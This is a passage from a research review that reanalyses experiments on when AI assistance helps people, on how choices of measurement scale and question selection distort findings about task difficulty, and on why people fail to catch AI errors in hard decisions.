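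A further test used 1,395 cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The score was the rate at which people kept their own right answers plus the rate at which they adopted the AI's right answers. Always copying the AI gives 0 + 1, never listening to it gives 1 + 0, and choosing blindly between the two answers also gives a total of 1. The actual total was 1.47, so people seemed to have some idea of which answer was right.

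All three arguments depend on knowing what the AI could do alone, which was poorly measured. The scores of 39% for Llama and 71% for GPT-4o come from runs in which the model had to reply with a single letter, without showing any working. When Chang and colleagues removed that restriction, GPT-4o's score on high-school mathematics rose from 49% to 85%, and Llama's from 30% to 64%. The AI could therefore solve many of the questions that were supposedly beyond it if it wrote out the steps, as a chatbot normally does. A person who copied a correct answer from the chat would then appear to have improved on a question the AI couldn't solve.

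The third test has the same weakness. If the chatbot was wrong in the single-letter run but right in the conversation, a person who answered correctly gets credit for resisting bad advice they never received.

One of Chang and colleagues' pilot studies also provides some direct evidence of copying. People changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and in 63 of those cases the new answer was the one the AI had given.

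Whether people and GPT-4o achieved complementarity also depends on the measure. Riedl and Weidmann say they did, because people using GPT-4o scored higher than the 71% it scored alone. But when each subject is weighted by its number of questions, GPT-4o scored about 87% when it could write freely, and people using it scored about 78%. On this fairer comparison, the experiment shows a large augmentation but no complementarity, much like the average study in the meta-analyses.

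Llama, the weaker model, left people more to contribute and did better by the same measure. Llama alone scored about 64% and people alone about 61%, while people who used Llama from the start scored about 69%. In mathematics, these users did about as well as Llama alone, but on moral scenarios they scored much closer to people alone than to Llama alone.

Riedl and Weidmann avoid most of the problem in another analysis, which uses the free-text scores. They looked at cases in which the person and the AI each had a less than 50% chance of being right alone. In these cases, people with AI were right 4.6 percentage points more often than they would have been by taking the answer of whichever was more likely to be right (95% credible interval 0.9 to 8.1). This is the best evidence in the paper that a conversation can produce better answers than either the person or the AI would give alone, though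 the effect is much smaller than the headline gains of 16 and 24 points.

### Skill with AI and weaker people's gains

People's ability with AI was only loosely related to their ability alone, with a correlation of 0.34. To find out what else mattered, Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate each person's messages for signs of theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what somebody else knows or believes. For example, a person might give the AI information it lacked, or ask whether it could be mistaken. People with higher ratings did better with AI and got more useful replies, but they did not do reliably better alone.

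The experiment can't show that thinking about the AI's knowledge caused the better results, because a clear, complete message gets a better reply whatever its writer was thinking.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at using the AI on easy questions had about the same advantage, in log-odds, on hard ones. They estimate that they would probably have detected a moderately large change in this advantage, but not a small one.

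The least able people also gained the most, and the spread in ability shrank by 59% when people had the AI. This finding and the one about hard questions could each hold without the other. For example, an AI that answered only easy questions would help weaker people but would not help anyone on hard ones. In this experiment, weaker people gained more mainly because they had more mistakes to correct. When a person would have got a question wrong alone, their simulated chance of getting it right with GPT-4o was about 70%, whether they were in the bottom, middle or top third of ability.

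### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann ran a similar analysis on Bansal and colleagues' data, which cover 1,621 people and 65,840 answers. Participants judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Those who had AI help saw its answer and its confidence, usually with an explanation, but couldn't ask it anything. Bansal and colleagues had chosen questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the two review tasks, they also offered a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI.

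People with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. Splitting the questions by whether the AI was right shows where the gains came from:

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change from people alone, AI right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
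| Change from people alone, AI wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

The AI's advice again helped most on the tasks where people were weakest. The overall gain was 3.5 points on book reviews, 7.4 on beer reviews and 11.1 on the LSAT. But all of the gain came from questions the AI got right. The AI got 23 questions wrong across the three tasks, and on all 23, people who saw its advice did worse than those who didn't.

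Bansal and colleagues' plots help explain why the tasks differed. The beer reviews and LSAT questions included many that most people struggled with but the AI got right. The book reviews included few of these, so the AI could help less.

The pairs also achieved only 38%, 36% and 21% of the improvement over the better partner that a perfect chooser would have achieved on the three tasks. The LSAT result is uncertain too, because it rests on only 20 questions. Accounting for how results might differ with other questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate the pair's lead over the better partner at 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

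They take the contrast between the two datasets as a sign that conversation works differently from one-way advice. This is plausible, because a chatbot, unlike a fixed label on a screen, can change its answer if the person adds a missing fact or asks for the working. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that the AI got right less than 10% of the time, even in free text, and picked out the conversations that still ended in a correct answer. In 49% of these with GPT-4o, and 43% with Llama, the AI had given the right answer during the chat, so the person's way of asking had produced a correct answer that the standard wording rarely did. In about a tenth of the conversations, the AI's answers improved as the exchange went on. Written-out working also lets people check for mistakes, such as slips in the arithmetic.

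However, a conversation can go wrong in ways that fixed advice can't. Chang and colleagues also examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had answered correctly by itself in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. The errors usually arose because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out a detail the problem needed, and less often because the person didn't follow good advice.

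The datasets are also harder to compare than they seem, because they define AI error differently. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, the person saw its wrong answer. In the chatbot data, the AI counted as wrong if it had failed a separate test, so it may well have been right in the conversation. The tasks and models also differed. A proper test would give people the same questions and the same AI, but let only half of them talk to it.

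### Forecasts with two hard questions

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of difficulty directly in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. They asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of commercial flights in operation and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

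Both GPT-4-Turbo groups made smaller errors than the control group, by 24% with the good instructions and 28% with the bad ones. Difficulty had no significant effect on how much either assistant helped. The estimated benefit on hard questions was smaller for the assistant with good instructions (p = 0.067) and slightly larger for the one with bad instructions (p = 0.50).

This is weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter, because the "hard" questions were just the two that a small group of participants had rated most difficult. One asked how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. The other asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and some participants seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price.

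When Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the Bitcoin question, both estimates changed direction. The good assistant now appeared to help more on the hard question (p = 0.055), and the bad assistant clearly helped less (p = 0.004). However, only one question was then left to represent all hard questions.

Participants had rated those two questions as hard, but the well-instructed assistant helped people on only one of them. Its own forecast of migrant arrivals was about 20% too high, and people using it made less than half the control group's average error. Its forecast of the hash rate was 49% too low, and people using it did no better than the control group.

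Less skilled forecasters didn't benefit more than skilled ones either, although a few short questions are a rough way to measure skill.

### Customer support and consulting

Studies of real work compare strong and weak workers more often than hard and easy tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that customer-support agents with access to an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novand low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled agents barely changed.

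The 2025 journal version of the study compares problems as well as workers. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where agents had little experience but the AI still had enough past examples to learn from. Rarity isn't quite the same as difficulty, since a rare request can be simple. Still, the gains peak in the middle for the same reason as in the mathematics scores, which is that AI helps most where it has knowledge that people lack.

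A field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), suggests one reason why weaker workers might gain more from AI. The lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth. Agents who follow more suggestions have more to gain when the suggestions are good, even if every customer's problem is equally hard.

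Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4. On tasks within the AI's competence, the consultants worked faster and produced better work, and the weaker consultants gained the most. On a task the researchers had chosen because it lay outside that competence, consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. A manager who knew only how hard consultants found each task could not have predicted whether the AI would help.

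### Programmers who kept tasks back

Studies of programmers usually measure time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take, which gave the researchers a measure of difficulty. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

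These programmers knew their projects extremely well, so they needed help about as little as any programmer does. They also used AI tools from early 2025.

METR, the research organisation behind the trial, started a new one in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include no change. METR (2026) considers the figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

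One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If others did the same, the trial is missing long tasks on which AI saves a great deal of time, which are the tasks needed to test whether AI helps most with the hardest work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the tasks that programmers did submit. AI cut the time by an estimated 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted would go much faster with AI, before they learned whether they could use it. They therefore seem to have had some sense of where AI would help, though that is a different judgement from how hard a task is.

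## How much of that pattern comes from the way it is measured?

Some of the pattern comes from how it is measured, but the existing data can't show how much. People can gain more points on hard questions than on easy ones even if AI helps equally with both, and sometimes even if it doesn't help at all. The cause can be a ceiling on scores, the scale of measurement, chance in which questions are classed as hard, or the choice of questions.

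### Less room on easy questions

Measuring gains in percentage points favours hard questions, because people have more room to improve on them. Someone who gets 95% of easy questions right alone can gain at most 5 points, however good the AI is, while someone who gets 40% of hard questions right alone can gain up to 60.

The benefit can also be measured as the share of people's mistakes that the AI removed. In Chang and colleagues' mathematics data, people who went straight to GPT-4o gained 14 points on elementary questions and 24 on college ones. But they had only 22 points to gain on the elementary questions, so 64% of their mistakes disappeared, compared with 33% at college level. In Bansal and colleagues' results, the gain in points was three times as large on the LSAT as on book reviews, but AI advice removed about the same share of mistakes, 27% on the LSAT and 28% on the book reviews.

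### The same help on three scales

The share of mistakes isn't a neutral measure either. Suppose an AI multiplies everyone's odds of a right answer by 3.32, which adds 1.2 on the log-odds scale. Someone who is right half the time alone has odds of 1. With the AI the odds are 3.32, and the chance of being right is 3.32/4.32, or 77%. The same multiplication gives these results at other levels:

| Right alone | Right with AI | Gain in points | Share of mistakes removed |
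|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 7 | 68% |
| 50% | 77% | 27 | 54% |
| 30% | 59% | 29 | 41% |
| 10% | 27% | 17 | 19% |
| 5% | 15% | 10 | 10% |

The AI's help is the same in every row when measured in odds. In percentage points, it peaks on fairly hard questions and shrinks on the hardest. As a share of mistakes, it keeps falling as questions get harder. A researcher measuring in percentage points would report that AI helps more as questions get harder if people's accuracy without AI ranged from 90% down to 30%, but would report the opposite if it ranged from 30% down to 5%.

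If AI multiplies the odds of a correct answer by k, the gain in percentage points peaks where unaided accuracy is 1/(1 + √k), which is about 35% in this example. The peak moves towards harder questions as the AI becomes more helpful, reaching 24% at k = 10.

The real mathematics scores closely resemble the invented ones. GPT-4o multiplied people's odds of answering correctly by about 3.2 on elementary questions, 3.4 on high-school questions and 2.8 on college questions. The gain rose from 14 points on elementary questions to 29 on high-school questions, which is roughly what equal help would produce. Llama's multipliers were 1.4, 2.0 and 1.3, which again suggests a peak in the middle. All these figures are imprecise. Based on Chang and colleagues' standard errors, the true multiplier for GPT-4o on college questions could be from about 1.3 to 6.

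Guessing also affects the pattern. The questions had four options, so a person who knows nothing still scores 25%, and people alone scored only 28% on the college questions. A common correction assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer picks one at random. Under that assumption, people alone knew 71% of the elementary answers, 21% of the high-school answers and 4% of the college answers. With GPT-4o, they knew 89%, 60% and 36%. The odds of knowing the answer therefore rise by factors of 3.5, 5.5 and 13.5, so AI seems to help far more on hard questions. But the last factor is very uncertain, because 28% is within one standard error of pure guessing. The data are consistent with either equal help at every level or extra help on the hardest questions.

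The extra right answers are still real. An employer deciding where to provide AI should count right answers, so points are the correct scale for that decision. The choice of scale matters for the stronger claim that AI is especially valuable where people are weakest.

### Questions that only looked hard

Take 100 invented questions that are all equally hard, so that anybody has a 60% chance of getting any of them right. Five people answer each one. By luck, some questions get two or fewer right answers and others get four or five. A researcher sorts the questions by these scores, and new people then answer them with an AI that is useless:

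| Right answers out of five | Score alone | Score with useless AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34% | 60% | +26 points |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 85% | 60% | −25 points |

About a third of the questions fall into each row. The AI appears to help a great deal on "hard" questions and to hurt on "easy" ones, although it had no effect and the questions were all equally difficult. This is regression to the mean, which appears whenever the same few answers are used both to rank the questions and as the baseline.

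Researchers can avoid this problem by using separate samples to rank the questions and to measure the baseline. If ten people answer each question alone, five of the answers can be used for the ranking and the other five for the baseline. In this example, the second five would average 60% on the supposedly hard questions, and the false gain would disappear. Researchers can also use difficulty labels that exist before anyone answers. The school levels in the mathematics data are such labels, so regression to the mean can't explain the differences between levels.

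### Who chose the questions

A test-writer can make the gain on hard questions large by choosing questions that are hard for people but not for the AI, or small by choosing ones that are hard for both. A small set of questions may also contain more of one kind by chance.

Bansal and colleagues' LSAT result rests on only 20 questions, and recruiting more people would not have shown whether it holds for others. Riedl and Weidmann checked how much the results depended on the particular questions by repeatedly giving them random weights and recalculating. The pair's lead over the better partner held up on book reviews (3.6 points, interval 1.0 to 6.6) and beer reviews (4.8 points, interval 1.0 to 7.2). On the LSAT, the hardest of the three tasks for people, the interval included zero. That interval is probably too narrow, because Riedl and Weidmann kept the AI's accuracy at 65% throughout, and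 it could easily have been different on another 20 questions.

Chang and colleagues used fewer college questions (38, compared with 95 at each of the other two levels) because most people in their pilots found them too difficult and tended to accept the AI's first answer without much discussion. That made sense for a study of conversations, but it left the least evidence about the hardest mathematics.

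### Mistakes that came before the advice

Researchers who examine only the final answers can also mistake the difficulty people have without help for an effect of AI. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found an example in an earlier trip-planning experiment by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), *Dealing with Uncertainty*. They gave 258 people trips at three levels of complexity, meaning the amount of information to take in. Some trips came with full details, and others depended on uncertain future conditions. People answered once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards.

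Liu looked only at the cases in which the advice was wrong. Final accuracy in the six groups ranged from 21% to 72% and varied strongly with complexity (p < 0.001). The accuracy of people's first answers, given before they saw the advice, had varied in much the same way. When Liu adjusted for this, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.119), so these results don't show that complexity makes people more vulnerable to bad advice. Across all the groups, accuracy was 47.3% before the bad advice and 45.7% after it, which suggests that people had made most of the mistakes before they saw the advice.

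With only 43 people in each group, the reanalysis can't rule out a modest effect of complexity. It also doesn't overturn the original finding by Salimzadeh and colleagues that people relied on the AI more, and less appropriately, when trips were complex and uncertain. Reliance can increase without reducing accuracy, as when someone replaces their own wrong answer with a wrong answer from the AI.

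Two other experiments in Liu's study show a difference that doesn't come from starting accuracy. In one, people without special training judged art, and in the other, dermatology professionals judged skin conditions. Both groups were right on about 51% of the cases with misleading advice before they saw it. Afterwards, accuracy was 34% for art and 44% for dermatology. The bad advice did more damage in the art experiment, but the tasks and people differed in too many ways to say why.

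### What Riedl and Weidmann's design settles

Riedl and Weidmann's model can in principle distinguish extra help on hard questions from the effects of the ceiling and the scale. If AI helps equally on all questions, the change it makes to a question's difficulty, γ, is unrelated to the question's difficulty for people alone, β. If it helps more on hard questions, γ falls as β rises. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o gives a net gain of 12 points on the easiest tenth of questions and 28 on the hardest, but these are percentage points, so they can't be used to tell which is the case. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that able people gain less partly because they have less room to improve, and the same must be true of easy questions. The model also doesn't account for guessing.

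Riedl and Weidmann partly correct for regression to the mean. On average, about 5 people answered each question alone and 15 answered it with AI. The model pulls each question's estimated difficulty towards the average, so if one person in five got a question right, it doesn't assume the true success rate is 20%. But the same unaided answers are used to estimate both a question's difficulty without AI (β) and the change in difficulty with AI (γ), because the assisted answers determine only the sum, β + γ. If β is too high by chance, γ comes out too low, which looks like extra help on a hard question. Pulling the estimates towards the average reduces this error, but only separate samples would remove it. Such a sample was available, because people who answered each question alone before opening the chat supplied another 3,056 unaided answers, but Riedl and Weidmann used these for other checks.

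Their finding that a person's boost from AI, in log-odds, is roughly constant across levels of difficulty does not settle the matter. They tested only whether some people's boost changes with difficulty more than other people's, after the model had removed the average change. If AI gave everybody the same extra help on hard questions, this test would not detect it.

Their choice of questions is less of a problem. They used 396 and treated them as a sample from a larger population, so the results should extend to similar multiple-choice questions, though not necessarily to other work. Questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the AI, with difficulty for people correlating at −0.40 with GPT-4o's success and −0.58 with Llama's. A simple comparison of easy and hard questions therefore mixes the effect of difficulty with the effect of the AI's lower accuracy on hard questions.

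The estimates also depend on the details of the statistical model. In a 2025 version of the analysis, Riedl and Weidmann estimated average gains of 29 points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. In the November 2026 version, with the same number of people, they estimated 24 and 16.

### What a sound test needs

In a sound test, researchers would rank the questions by difficulty before the main experiment, using an outside label or the answers of people who take no further part. Five answers per question are too few to rank them reliably. If half of all people would get a question right, an estimate of that share from five answers has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for fifty answers. New participants would then answer the same questions, with AI help on a random selection for each person. Researchers could also record each participant's answer before showing the AI's advice,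 as in the trip-planning experiment, but committing to an answer may change how people use the AI.

Researchers should draw the questions from a defined pool by a fixed rule, with many at each level of difficulty. They also need to know how often the AI, in the form people will use, gets each question right. Otherwise they can't tell whether the AI helps less on the hardest questions because people use it badly or because it is right less often.

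The test needs to include both cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, with separate results for each. In the art experiment, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). If the test included only cases where the AI is wrong, a warning that simply put people off using AI would look like a success.

Researchers need to choose the scale in advance and use an analysis that allows for a peak at middle difficulty. Publishing the raw scores with and without AI at every difficulty level would let others recalculate the result on a different scale.

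Such a test would need about 2,800 answers at each level with AI, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 29-point gain at one level from a 24-point gain at another, even if researchers ignored differences between questions. Chang and colleagues' whole dataset, including their pilots, has 116 answers from people who took college questions straight to GPT-4o.

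## Why do people check AI advice poorly on hard decisions?

People check AI advice poorly on hard decisions largely because checking it often takes the same knowledge as making the decision. When an explanation makes mistakes easy to see, people catch more of them, even in hard tasks. But they also miss mistakes that would take seconds to find, because they have no particular reason to doubt the answer.

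### Reliance rises when a task feels hard

People tend to rely on AI more as tasks get harder. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people exploring data in charts used the AI's suggestions 57% of the time on a hard task and 50% on an easy one, although the suggestions were less accurate on the hard task. The effect was small, and few of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant (3.0% on the hard task and 1.5% on the easy one). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that people without expertise rely on AI more as a task becomes more complex.

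How hard a task feels may matter more than how hard it objectively is. Parkes found that people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt difficult, rather than when it was objectively complex (described in Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*). Reliance also varied with confidence from question to question in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where 27 people solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that conflicted with their own.

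That would work well if people felt unsure exactly when they were wrong, but Spitzer and colleagues' picture experiment suggests that confidence can vary widely between cases they get right equally often.

Relying more on AI for hard decisions can be reasonable. A person who would be right 30% of the time alone should usually accept the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time. But AI often makes more errors on hard tasks too, so people may rely on it most where there are the most errors to catch. Explanations are supposed to help people catch these errors, but the results of two experiments seem to conflict on when they do.

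### Mazes with the path drawn in

Several earlier studies had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance on AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was because checking the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task.

To test this, they asked 340 people to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes had 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 cells. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. All participants saw the suggested exit, and half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

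The estimates below show how much the drawn path reduced overreliance, in what appear to be log-odds:

| Maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25×25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50×50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Only the last reduction is clearly different from zero. It is measured in log-odds, and it means the path divided the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about 5.7. Someone who would accept half of the wrong exits without the path would accept about 15% with it.

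The experiment doesn't show that the path helps more in large mazes than in medium ones, because the two intervals overlap and Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test the difference. In the small mazes, there was little overreliance for the path to reduce. Without it, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 50 times lower than in the medium mazes.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the result by treating overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. A minimal version of the argument uses three quantities:

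- v is the value of a right answer to the person.
- e is the chance that the AI is wrong.
- c is the cost of checking, in effort or time.

If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worth v − c. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth (1 − e)v. Checking therefore pays when

c < e × v

In a small maze, a person can trace the route at a glance, so checking the AI's suggestion takes little effort with or without a drawn path. In a large maze, tracing the route alone takes more effort than it seems worth, so people accept the suggestion without checking. They are more likely to check when the path is drawn, because following a line and looking for walls is much easier than searching for a way out.

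The inequality also implies that people should check less when explanations are harder to use and more when right answers pay better. Vasconcelos and colleagues found both effects. In both medium and large mazes, overreliance was 1.63 higher when they gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right") than when they drew it. The written directions didn't reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance by 0.93. With an AI that is wrong one time in five, checking a maze is worth at most 10 cents at the higher bonus and a fifth of a cent at the lower one, and people in many online experiments have similarly little reason to check.

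Making the error obvious had the largest effect. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

Real explanations rarely expose an error so plainly. Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried a different task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted in one paragraph or in five. They registered two studies but stopped early because the effects looked small. They think five paragraphs were still easy to skim, which fits their account. The maze results show that explanations can reduce overreliance under the right conditions, but not how often real tasks meet them.

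The inequality also implies that as AI improves and e falls, it makes sense to spend less effort on checking. People may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

### Biographies with highlighted words

Zhang and colleagues studied decision difficulty, where several answers look plausible. This differs from the difficulty of a large maze, which takes effort but which anyone can solve by trying long enough.

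In one study, 200 people read short biographies and said whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple AI model suggested an answer based only on which words appeared in the text. For 97 of the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that counted most for and against the AI's answer.

To measure decision difficulty, Zhang and colleagues used answers that people gave without AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty of a biography is

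d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is there because, with five options, the most popular answer must have at least 20% of the votes. The value of d is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.5 if 60% agree, and 1 if all five professions are equally popular. A biography counts as easy if people agree on a profession, even the wrong one.

The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, with difficulties from 0.10 to 0.66. Each participant saw five of them with the AI's answer, mixed in with 14 that the AI got right. Overreliance rose steeply with difficulty. On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039), and on the hardest biographies the highlights seemed to increase overreliance slightly.

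This evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit of highlights for choosing the correct profession did not change significantly with difficulty (p = 0.118). The statistical model they describe allows for differences between people but not between biographies, so the result might change with a different set of 14 biographies.

People sometimes give the same wrong answer as the AI without having seen its advice. To reduce the number of these cases, Zhang and colleagues dropped biographies on which the most common unaided answer matched the AI's. They also compared people with and without AI on easy, medium and hard biographies. AI increased agreement with the wrong answer at all three levels of difficulty, but highlights did not significantly change the size of the increase at any level. The suggestion that highlights backfire on the hardest decisions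 is therefore tentative.

### When checking is easier than solving

The results of the two experiments are consistent because the tasks were hard in different ways and the explanations gave different kinds of information. Anyone can check a path drawn on a maze, because a path that crosses a wall is wrong regardless of which exit is right. Highlighted words show why the AI chose its answer, but not whether the answer is correct. Suppose the AI calls someone a physician and highlights "patients" and "clinic". A reader who already thinks the person is a psychologist can see that those words fit both professions, but a reader who can't decide learns only that the AI relied on the same ambiguous words.

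An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than finding it. Making a maze larger widens that gap, because the maze gets harder to solve while the line stays fairly easy to follow. Making a biography more ambiguous doesn't widen it, because people use the same judgement to choose an answer and to check it. Zhang and colleagues connect their result to a similar theory by Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations improve reliance only when people can use them to verify the AI's answer.

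For some decisions, no explanation can let people verify the AI's advice at the time. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, distinguish tasks in which people define the right answer from tasks in which later events determine it. People can usually agree on whether a review is positive, but nobody can confirm in advance that a defendant will reoffend. When Liu, Lai and Tan let people change the details of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed, people found the AI more useful but did not make better decisions.

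This account combines results from two experiments that differ in several ways, and neither tested it directly. The written directions in the maze study come closest to a direct test, because they changed how much effort checking took without changing the task. A fuller test would vary both how ambiguous the decision is and how easily people can check the explanation.

### A comparison with visual puzzles and LSAT questions

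Cohen and colleagues' other experiments allow a rough test. Each person answered either ten visual puzzles, in which they had to find the missing panel in a pattern, or ten LSAT questions. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. Some participants also read a language model's explanation of the AI's answer.

With these explanations, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors on the LSAT but only 16.2% on the visual puzzles. This difference fits the account's prediction, because people can compare a written argument with the text of an LSAT question, but they have to translate a verbal description of shapes back into the picture, as they would with written directions through a maze.

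Some of the LSAT participants read explanations by human experts instead, and they corrected 36.2% of the errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. People rated the language model's explanations as clearer than the experts' (4.4 versus 3.7 out of 5). This fits the idea that explanations work better when they are easier to check, though a clear explanation is not necessarily easy to check.

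The comparison between puzzles and LSAT questions has limitations, however. The explanations came from different models, each group had only 20 people, and nobody measured how much effort checking took. To correct an error, people also had to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's. People working alone solved only 24.6% of the visual puzzles, so many who spotted an error may have been unable to fix it. Cohen and colleagues had no unaided group on the LSAT, so we can't tell from their data how much of the gap comes from the explanations.

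### Cheap checks that people skip

Shaw and Nave (2026) report in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people often miss errors that are easy to find, which they would catch if they weighed the effort of checking sensibly. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but simple addition shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

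Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access opened the chat on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

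The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were ones people find tempting anyway, and people without it were right only 45.8% of the time. Accuracy is a more informative measure. It fell to 31.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong and rose to 71.0% when it was set to be right. These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect on those who consulted it was probably larger.

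In another of the experiments, with 450 people, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. As in the mazes, people checked more when they had more to gain from it. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though checking took little effort. Because rewards and feedback came together, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from wanting to check and how much from learning that the chatbot makes mistakes.

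### Losing the sense of not knowing

People who can't check an answer can still admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes them less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong.

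In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Another experiment also measured confidence:

| No money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence, out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People with AI were about a third as likely to be right as people without it, and more than twice as confident. Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one raised accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%, but did not significantly change how often they declined to answer. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, the share of questions they declined to answer with AI rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% without AI.

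These experiments show what happens when AI is wrong, but they don't measure how often it is wrong. Participants could not have known that the questions were a trap, and it can be sensible to accept an answer from a usually reliable source. Marcoccia and colleagues used a fairly weak model and found that stronger ones often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Still, a 46-point rise in confidence is hard to justify when people had no evidence beyond the AI's answer.

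Explanations can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer to a visual puzzle raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left confidence about the same. Reading or viewing an explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but did not raise accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on self-assessment and AI, describes a similar finding that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

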